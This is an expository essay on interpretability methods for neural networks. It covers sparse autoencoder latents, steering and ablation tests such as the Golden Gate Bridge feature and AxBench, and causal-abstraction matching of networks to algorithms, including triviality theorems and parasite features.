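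Even a dictionary with perfectly distinct latents would be canonical only relative to a choice of concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, require latents and concepts to correspond one to one, but they acknowledge that this depends on first fixing the level of detail, such as whether "blue square" is one concept or two. They also found that the latents accounting for the largest share of activity were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, which is hidden by an average score that weights every latent equally.

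### What "the harbour feature" refers to

"Latent 4127" refers to an existing entry in Ines's dictionary, but "the network's harbour feature" might refer to nothing. The network's activation space contains every direction, including latent 4127's, so the second phrase refers to that direction only if something about the network singles it out.

Suppose Ines trains 95 more dictionaries and finds a close match for latent 4127 in all of them. This would rule out the random starting values as the reason it appeared, but the method could still be the reason, because every run minimised the same loss on the same text. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they examined, so a gap such as the one at "short" can be repeatable and still be a product of the training objective. A match in dictionaries with other designs, sizes and training texts would be better evidence.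 If latent 4127 never reappeared, Ines should drop the word "the" from her claim, but she might still show that the latent lies in a region that every run uses for ships and coasts.

Paulo and Belrose draw a more relaxed conclusion, that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. The dictionary with six latents suits someone who wants to find everything blue, and the one with nine suits someone who wants to find blue squares. Once Ines has chosen a dictionary, her labels still depend on facts about it and the network, such as latent 4127 being active on 72 of the 100 harbour passages. Whether the dictionary is useful is also a factual question, which she can answer by comparing it with a random one.

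The pragmatic view does rule out listing all of a model's features to check that none is dangerous, which researchers had hoped to do. If a company trains one dictionary and finds no latent for deception, a second run with another seed might produce one. Only one of Paulo and Belrose's two runs, for example, produced a latent for Supreme Court citations.

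## Changing a feature and watching the output

Even if latent 4127 turned up in every dictionary Ines trained, she would know only when it is active. To find out what the network does with it, she has to change it during a run and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Researchers mostly do this by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, or by ablation, which removes the activation's component along that direction.

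### Adding a direction and taking it away

For a direction $\phi$ of length 1, the two changes are

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the reading along $\phi$ is $\phi^\top h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$ and raises the reading to 5. Ablation gives $(0.8, -0.6)$ and lowers it to 0. The reading along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 1 in all three cases.

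With a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually clamp a latent, which means setting it to a chosen value $c$ and leaving everything else alone:

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i .$$

Clamping a latent to zero ablates the latent, but can leave some of the activation along its direction. Suppose the dictionary contains $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_2 = (1, 0)$, and the encoder splits the same activation $(2, 1)$ into $1.25\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_2$. Setting latent 1 to zero leaves $(1.25, 0)$, which still has a component of 0.75 along $d_1$ because $d_2$ points partly in the same direction.

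These experiments concern a feature's output side, which is its effect on the text the network produces. Its input side is whatever activates it. When a feature is labelled a "harbour feature", readers usually expect it to be active on harbours and expect the network to write about harbours when the feature is increased.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known case with evidence on both sides is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, about 65 per cent of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Essentially all of the strongest activations of latent 31,164,353 were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

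To measure how specific the Golden Gate Bridge latent was, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the label cleanly describes the activating text). Strong activations scored highly. Weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post published soon afterwards, objects that when the latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the high scores for strong activations, because weak activations may far outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, which is a reason to claim only that high activations indicate the bridge.

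The latent was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. To test other languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they printed, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent. They call this a basic check because they had no unbiased way to collect texts about the bridge and count how many the latent missed.

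Anthropic researchers clamped Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value. In one example, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic reported more generally that Claude's responses started to focus on the bridge when the feature was turned up.

| Test | Part of the claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from Claude 3 Opus | High readings go with references to the bridge | What weak readings mean |
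| Wikipedia sentences and pictures | The latent tracks more than an English phrase | How many mentions it misses |
| Clamping to ten times the maximum | The latent can turn the output towards the bridge | Whether the model relies on it at normal strengths |

The steering result is informative because the researchers chose the label before steering, looking only at what activated the latent. They then steered on prompts where the latent was inactive. The output could have been about ferries or had no clear topic, instead of matching the label.

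They tested another latent, for errors in code, more thoroughly. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, so it doesn't detect only typos in code. When they clamped it to a high value on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with an error, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the error. Two opposite effects that both fit the label are less likely to be a coincidence than a single change of topic.

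### Latents whose two sides differ

Labels written from the passages that activate a feature often fail to predict how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The inputs and outputs together suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which a label based on either alone would not convey.

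One study compared the usual labels with labels from two methods based on outputs. The first method multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that turns activations into scores for each word, and lists the words with the highest and lowest results. The second amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the words whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model turns the list into a short description.

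A label can be tested on the output side by steering the model with its feature and with two random ones, then having a judge model pick out the texts that match the label. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right for 49 per cent of the usual labels and for 57 and 55 per cent of the two output-based kinds, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The usual labels were better at predicting what activates the feature. Combining all the evidence gave the best results on both tests.

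The researchers also compared the input and output labels of 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the latents. For 23 per cent, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 per cent, the output label was a broader version of the input label. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation between the labels. Bad labelling is unlikely to explain these cases, since each label had successfully predicted the input or output behaviour it described.

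Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 tend to reflect the words that activate them, while those in late layers tend to promote particular words in the output. Few latents do both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Arad and colleagues count this as a failure to steer, but it is also what one would expect if the latent represents the current word as "primary", since "school" is a likely next word.

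Another latent, in layer 22, promoted "hair" and at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Yet none of the words that most activated it were among those it promoted. Its input side may still be related to hair, because a latent that helps to predict the next word could be active on "her long blonde", before "hair" has appeared. The measure compares individual words, so it cannot distinguish that case from a real mismatch.

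### Latents that perform a function

Some latents may have no fixed set of output words. For example, a latent that helps a network copy a word from earlier in the prompt should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) call such latents pointer-like and contrast them with value-like latents, which are tied to stable information such as the country a city is in.

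Researchers looked for pointer-like latents in Gemma 2 2B with four tasks, such as repeating a word that had followed the same random sequence earlier. They kept latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples, across many different prompts. On a task that required matching words to arbitrary labels, removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

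Next they removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next word changed. If $\bar h$ is the reconstructed activation in context $c$ and $\phi_c$ stands for the rest of the network, the effect of latent $j$ is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c(\bar h - z_j d_j) - \phi_c(\bar h) .$$

The change inside the brackets always lies along $d_j$, but the resulting change in the output may not, because later layers combine the first change with the rest of the prompt. Only three of 239 pointer-like candidates had effects that pointed consistently in one direction, counting a latent once for each task that selected it. Value-like latents had more orderly effects. Of the 10,632 with enough data, between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the type of dictionary, had effects confined to a few directions, though only 25 had a single consistent direction.

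The way pointer-like latents were selected made some of this inconsistency likely. A latent that is active across prompts with different right answers, and helps with each of them, has to raise the probability of different words each time. The result for value-like latents is more surprising, and it weakens the common view that a latent for France just makes French things more probable. Many latents of both kinds also fitted none of the patterns tested, so it is safer to say that their effects are rarely consistent than to say what the inconsistent ones do instead.

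A pointer-like latent could still match a human concept, since people have the concept of copying. To test that label, one would have to remove the latent and check whether the model gets worse at copying, regardless of which word is copied, rather than look at a list of the words the latent promotes.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detecting and steering concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from published labels of sparse autoencoder latents. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that did not. For steering, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic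 mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. The researchers chose each steering strength using half the instructions and scored it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
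| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but almost the worst at steering. Choosing a latent by how well it detected labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. How well a feature detects a concept is therefore poor evidence of how well it steers the output.

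A perfect detector can be a bad direction to push along. For example, let $t$ be 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, let $n$ be an unrelated quantity, and let the activation be $h = (t + n,\; n)$. The detector $(1, -1)$ computes $(t + n) - n = t$, so it is always right. But the concept moves the activation along $(1, 0)$, while pushing along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't change. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept would recover $(1, 0)$ if $n$ had the same average in both groups, which may be part of why that method steered better than the probe.

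Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels could also cause low scores for latents. Later work suggests that the choice of latent and label matters a lot. Arad and colleagues briefly amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and kept only those that clearly promoted their own words. On two layers of the larger model, the remaining latents scored 0.546 and 0.470, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. The filter explains only part of the improvement, because the new set-up scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also makes the test easier by dropping the concepts whose latents fail it.

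Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that people had put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed a check on steering ability. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA on several forums but was still behind prompting. Removing the check made only a modest difference. For these latents at least, a label chosen from what activates them predicted their effect on the output, and the tags came from people who knew nothing about the latents. The result covers only the best matches, so it is consistent with the poor average in AxBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical association to a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

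Prompting's advantage over changing a latent is weak evidence about whether the latent matches a concept, because developers train these models to follow instructions but not to work with altered activations.

### From steering to meaning

Steering along a direction can raise the scores of bridge words even if the direction does not represent bridges. If we ignore a normalising step, the last layer gives each word $w$ the score $u_w^\top h$, where $u_w$ is the word's output vector and $h$ is the hidden state. Steering adds $\alpha\phi$ to $h$, which changes the score by $\alpha\, u_w^\top \phi$. With $\alpha > 0$, half of all directions $\phi$ raise the score of "bridge". Choosing $\phi = u_{\text{bridge}}$ always raises it, even in a network with random weights.

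The same algebra applies to output-based labels made by multiplying a feature's vector by the word matrix. Near the last layer, such a label is almost guaranteed to agree with the words the feature promotes. The label is informative when it predicts something else, such as what activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on latents that had seemed inactive. Prompts built from output-based labels activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those in another part of the network. They made about 1,600 attempts per latent, so how much the labels helped depends on how many latents random words would have activated.

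Effects that go beyond related words are better evidence for meaning. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. They clamped it to five times its maximum while the model read code that called a multiplication function on 1 and 2. The model gave the output as 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. Merely promoting words about addition would probably not produce the correct sum, but promoting "3" would, so the test should be repeated with other numbers.

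The strength of the push is a separate problem. Let $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ again, and take two activations at right angles, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. Adding $20\,\phi$ gives $(14, 17)$ and $(11, 18)$, whose cosine is 0.99. The two now point in almost the same direction, and the later layers receive an activation unlike any in training, so their output may reveal little about how they normally function. Wu and colleagues found that stronger pushes made the models follow instructions less well with every steering method they tested, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage".

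This doubt applies to the experiment that set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum. The result still supports a link between the latent and the topic, because the damage cannot explain why the output was about that bridge and not something else. But it doesn't show that the latent has this effect at the values it takes in ordinary text. Repeating the experiment at one or two times the maximum would help, as would comparing it with pushes along random directions that disturb the output equally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues controlled for disturbance by matching how far each push changed the model's predictions. Such controls matter because an editing test can give good scores to directions that are only partly learned, as the results with random dictionaries showed.

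### When ablation shows too little

Ablation tests whether the network needs a feature by removing it, which avoids large pushes. If the effect is large compared with that of removing other features of similar activity, this is good evidence that the network needs the feature. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the rest of the network may compensate.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer partly compensated. (Attention layers move information between tokens.) This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect in many models after removing single attention heads, the units that make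 up an attention layer. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and varied from head to head.

Suppose a latent adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer adds 2 when the latent is removed. Removing the latent lowers the score by only 1, so it looks a third as important as it was. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that full removal tests only one point on a scale, so it can't show whether the later layer switches on at a threshold or always compensates in proportion to the amount removed. Removing half the latent's value could distinguish the two. The score would fall by 0.5 if the layer compensates in proportion, or by 1.5 if it has not yet switched on, which is more than the fall after removing the whole latent.

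If the model could still discuss the Golden Gate Bridge with latent 31,164,353 removed, that latent would not be its only representation of the bridge, though the model might still normally use the latent.

### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Joshi and colleagues use a direction that makes a model refuse requests to illustrate the difference between steering a model and knowing what a feature means. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that effect under the tested conditions. This does not show that the direction is the only refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against new attempts to trick the model. They call what steering identifies a "control handle", which may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally take.

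To conclude from this that "the model represents refusal", they ask for evidence that the direction keeps its effect on new kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that changes to it combine as expected with the model's other computations. Someone who uses "represents" more loosely may still want these tests, because they help show whether changing the direction will work next time.

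*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* describes the Anthropic result as a vector component that "encoded the concept 'Golden Gate Bridge'". Steering alone would not justify that wording by Joshi and colleagues' standard. The tests with languages and pictures add substantial support, because they make it unlikely that the latent is tied only to some English words. A more cautious claim would be that high activation of the latent accompanies references to the bridge, and that increasing it by a very large amount makes the model talk about the bridge.

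An experiment on the stronger claim could use plain questions, such as which city the bridge is in or what colour it is, without amplifying the latent. Researchers would instead give the latent the value it has on a question about another bridge. As a control, they would do the same with other, equally active latents. If only the first change stopped the model from identifying the bridge, that would be evidence that the model uses the latent to do so. Such swaps between runs keep each latent within its normal range, and researchers also use them to test whether a whole network follows a proposed algorithm.

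## Matching a network to an algorithm, and when any match can be found

A claim that a network follows an algorithm combines several feature claims. If a language model adds 27 and 64 the way schoolchildren do, some part of its activations must represent the carried one, and that part must depend on the ones digits and affect the tens digit. Such a claim can be almost trivial if the person making it is free to choose what counts as a part, even though requiring every part to fit sounds stricter than matching one latent to one label.

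### Patterns that fit anything

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the physical world behind their perceptions. On this view, they know that it contains things related in a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be hardly any knowledge. In logic, any set of pairs is a relation, so any collection with enough things in it has a relation with the required pattern.

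Suppose someone claims that some relation links the four objects on a desk in the same way that "manages" links a manager to three employees. We can define such a relation by pairing the stapler with the pen, the cup and the key. Any four objects can be paired this way, so the claim is true of all of them, and we learn from it only that there are four objects. The claim would be more informative if it specified the relation in advance, for example as "is heavier than".

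In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. Suppose a program goes through state A, then B, then A again, and a rock's physical state changes slightly each minute. If "A" means whatever state the rock is in during the first or third minute, and "B" means whatever state it is in during the second, then the rock also goes through A, B and A. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple program with a fixed list of states. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program.

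Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a program also determines what would have happened from another state or with another input. Chalmers found that requiring the mapping to cover these other cases was not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial could meet that requirement for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, each corresponding to a different part of the physical system, with matching causal links between the parts.

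*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this idea precise with causal abstraction, a theory that interpretability researchers already use to compare networks with algorithms.

### Causal abstraction on the same-or-different task

Their main example is a psychology task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two circles and two stars, because the objects match in both pairs. It is also yes for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, because the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is no for two circles and a star with a moon. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons have not.

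The first step is to propose an algorithm. Let $B_1$ be $1$ if the objects in the first pair are the same and $-1$ if they differ, and define $B_2$ in the same way for the second pair. The answer is $C = B_1 B_2$, where $1$ means yes and $-1$ means no. This is only one hypothesis, because other algorithms give the same answers without calculating $B_2$ separately.

The second step is to find $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the network with an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Suppose that a layer has two neurons with the values

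$$n_1 = 0.6\,B_1 - 0.8\,B_2, \qquad n_2 = 0.8\,B_1 + 0.6\,B_2 .$$

Neither neuron corresponds to either variable, but the map

$$\varphi(n_1, n_2) = (0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2,\; -0.8\,n_1 + 0.6\,n_2)$$

recovers $B_1$ as its first value and $B_2$ as its second. This map is a rotation. An alignment map must be reversible, because the researcher has to put altered values back into the network.

The third step is to swap a variable's value between two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on both, translates both activations, replaces one value of the base with the source's value, and translates the result back:

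$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the chosen value taken from } \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

The network then finishes its run on the base from $h'$.

Suppose the base has two pairs of identical objects and the source has two pairs of different ones. Their activations are $(-0.2, 1.4)$ and $(0.2, -1.4)$, and the network correctly outputs "yes" for both. The map turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives $(-1, 1)$, which corresponds to the activation $(-1.4, -0.2)$. The algorithm outputs "no" when the objects in the first pair differ and those in the second pair match. If the network implements the algorithm, it must output "no" from this activation, although it output "yes" for both original inputs.

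Swapping one neuron at a time would not have this effect. The map gives $(1.24, 0.68)$ when only the first neuron takes its value from the source, and $(-1.24, -0.68)$ when only the second does. In each case the two values have the same sign, so a network that uses only the signs would still output "yes".

The last step is to repeat the test with many new pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50 per cent.

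Researchers usually don't know the right map in advance. In distributed alignment search, a common method, they keep the network fixed and train the map to make the outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work with this method matched a trained network to the algorithm above by using a rotation, where no grouping of individual neurons had worked.

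This test largely meets Chalmers's requirements. Swaps show what would have happened if a variable had been different, and each variable has its own place. But that place is in the map's output, so how demanding the test is depends on which maps it allows.

### The theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

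1. One could write all the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation from which the network would output that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
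5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers also proved that transformers, the usual design for language models, meet the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model may be unable to output certain words, but this seems to be rare in practice.

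The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. It first gives each activation that can occur in an ordinary run a new code, in which each number identifies the whole activation. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. A swap then produces a mixture of codes from different inputs, which never occurs in an ordinary run. The mixture contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The reverse map sends the mixture to a spare activation from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption ensures that there are enough spare activations.

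In the example with shapes, the mixture is enough to tell that the source has different objects in its first pair and the base has identical objects in its second. Under the algorithm, the answer should then be "no", so the map sends the mixture to an activation that makes the network output "no". The network only has to be able to output "no". It does not have to compare any shapes, because that comparison was done in building the map.

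The result resembles Newman's. With unrestricted maps, "this network implements algorithm A" means only that the network solves the task, keeps its inputs distinct, can produce every answer from every layer and is large enough. Two researchers who proposed different algorithms for the task would both be right. A flexible mapping was one of the four sources of triviality for claims about single features, and here it affects claims about a whole system of features.

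### Matches in untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps. They used reversible neural networks, whose size they could vary, for the non-linear maps.

They began with the same-or-different task, in which each object was a list of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned to answer more than 99 per cent of the questions correctly. They then tried to match it to three algorithms. The first makes both comparisons before working out the answer. The second compares only the first pair as a separate step. The third copies the first object and does everything else in one final step.

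With linear maps, the first two algorithms matched the early layers much better than the third layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might have taken this as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer.

The third algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, although further tests suggested that the network's activations do contain a copy of the first object. The researchers think their map was probably too small to use it. A failed search for a map therefore doesn't show that there is no match.

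They also tried untrained networks. On the small network, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent for the first algorithm in the best of five runs. They then tested four Pythia language models on a task with names. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps produced near-perfect matches with untrained models of every size.

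These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They are possible because the score counts only runs with a swap. In an ordinary run, without a swap, the map and its reverse cancel out, so an untrained network makes its usual mistakes. A network can therefore score 100 per cent on a set of swaps without following the algorithm, or even solving the task, in ordinary runs.

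The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The learned maps worked on new texts with names from the training data, but their accuracy was low when the texts contained only new names.

### A true match that explains nothing

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition of implementation, which they understand as a kind of control. If a suitable map exists, someone who had it could set any of the algorithm's variables inside the network, leave the others alone, and get the output the algorithm would produce. In this sense a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains how a system works.

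They illustrate this with a circuit that has two intermediate parts. One part, $D_1$, compares the first pair, and the other, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. In the notation above, $D_1 = B_1$ and $D_2 = B_1 B_2$. No part of the circuit compares only the second pair, but the result of that comparison can still be calculated as $B_2 = D_1 D_2$, since $B_1^2 = 1$. (A non-linear Othello probe can recover the colour of a disc by the same kind of multiplication.) This gives a map from the circuit to the algorithm with two comparisons. Setting $B_1$ to "different" through this map requires fixing $D_1$ and also rewiring $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair. The rewired circuit would give the right outputs, but many people would still deny that the original circuit compares the second pair.

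Geiger and colleagues could hardly ask for more than such a map if the aim were to explain a fixed set of behaviour that was already completely known. But researchers almost always know only a sample of what a system does, and they want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should succeed with arrows too. If she fails, the part of her mind that seemed to represent "the same" may represent it only for a narrower range of things.

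The lookup table in the proof cannot be used to make such predictions, because building it requires already knowing which activations lead the network to which answers. The claim that the network implements an algorithm through this table is true, but it doesn't help predict what the network will do on inputs the builder hasn't already taken into account.

Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn such maps in practice. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but researchers matched the other algorithms quite easily, even to untrained networks. So the difficulty of learning a map does not reliably prevent trivial matches.

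A critic who insists that the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ does not "really" implement the two comparisons may disagree with Geiger and his co-authors only about words. Both sides can agree on what every change to the circuit would do, and on whether the two-comparison algorithm would help to predict the circuit's behaviour with arrows. They would then differ only on whether to call an unhelpful match an implementation.

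### Restricting the maps to linear ones

Interpretability researchers usually allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. Such maps cannot store an arbitrary lookup table, so a good match is harder to get. The restriction still needs a justification, because the definition of causal abstraction does not require it.

One reason is that the next layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the rest of the network can easily use any variable that a weighted sum can isolate. Geiger and colleagues consider this a reasonable rule of thumb. They expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to something native to how the network works, and linear maps may help to find such variables.

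In the experiments on Pythia, the model with 410 million parameters began to master the task with names around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its score is no evidence that the model had learned anything. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues cannot formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

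Comparing the trained network with the untrained one is useful even without a theory of how networks store information. As with the random baselines for sparse autoencoders, if a kind of map matches the algorithm to the trained network much better than to the untrained one, training must have produced some of the match.

Allowing only linear maps may also hide real structure. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, and no linear map can separate the two. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stores an algorithm's variable in a non-linear form, but most searches have used linear maps, which might have missed it. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case.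 When there is no good reason to expect linear storage, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had already met this difficulty with large probes.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can also produce a misleading match by connecting two unrelated directions and making them look like one variable.

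Their first example uses English verbs. A singular subject takes "is" and a plural one takes "are", whatever the subject's gender. An absurd algorithm outputs "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", and a competent language model does not follow it. They then add one neuron to the model, with a value of $-1$ for masculine subjects and $1$ for feminine ones. It has no connections to later layers, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

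A rotation can still exploit it. Suppose that the first number of an activation is the new neuron and the second is a direction that controls the verb, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are $(-1, -0.5)$ for the man and $(1, -0.5)$ for the woman. Let $v$ be the direction halfway between the two axes, with length 1. Swapping the value along $v$ gives

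$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v .$$

With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the difference is $(2, 0)$, and the swap adds $(1, 1)$ to the base. The result is $(0, 0.5)$, so the model outputs "are".

| Base | Source | Activation after the swap | Model's output | Absurd algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | $(0, 0.5)$ | are | are |
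| woman | man | $(0, -1.5)$ | is | is |
| man | man | $(-1, -0.5)$ | is | is |
| woman | woman | $(1, -0.5)$ | is | are |

The match fails only in the last row, where the swap changes nothing and the model behaves as usual. Researchers who tested only pairs of different gender would see a perfect match. Sutter and colleagues included same-gender pairs when they trained maps on real models, but counted an unchanged output as correct for these pairs.

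Real models don't contain useless neurons like this one, but they do contain directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, which help them predict "he" or "she". A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction like these, which separates the inputs, with a steering direction, which changes the output. Both directions are real, but the model's ordinary computation doesn't connect them.

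### When a linear map can join two directions

For any reversible linear map, a swap of one value has the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w .$$

The swap reads the two inputs along $r$ and moves the base along $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same, as with $v$ above. In other linear maps they can differ, so $r$ can track gender while $w$ pushes strongly towards a different verb.

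Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists under three conditions. There must be a discriminative direction and a steering direction, and the classes of inputs must be far enough apart. Let $k$ be the strength with which the map turns a difference along the first direction into a push along the second. The two classes differ by more than $2\delta$ along the discriminative direction, and inputs within a class differ by at most $s$. Let $M$ be a push large enough to give any input the other output, and $g$ the smallest push that could move an input across a threshold by accident. The map then needs a $k$ with

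$$\frac{M}{2\delta} < k < \frac{g}{s} .$$

$k$ must be large enough that a swap between classes always changes the output, but small enough that a swap within a class never does. Such a $k$ exists whenever $g/s$ is greater than $M/2\delta$, which is the third condition. The two directions must also not be parallel. These conditions do not require the model to connect the two directions.

A rotation can only push a value by a limited amount, so the corresponding theorem for rotations requires the classes to be further apart. In the example with the man and the woman, no rotation can push the verb value by more than 1. If the ordinary value were $-5$ instead of $-0.5$, no rotation that combined these two directions could make the model output "are", but another linear map could.

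In the proofs, a swap within a class counts as correct if it doesn't change the output. A complete match therefore also requires the model's ordinary outputs to agree with the algorithm, as the last row of the table shows.

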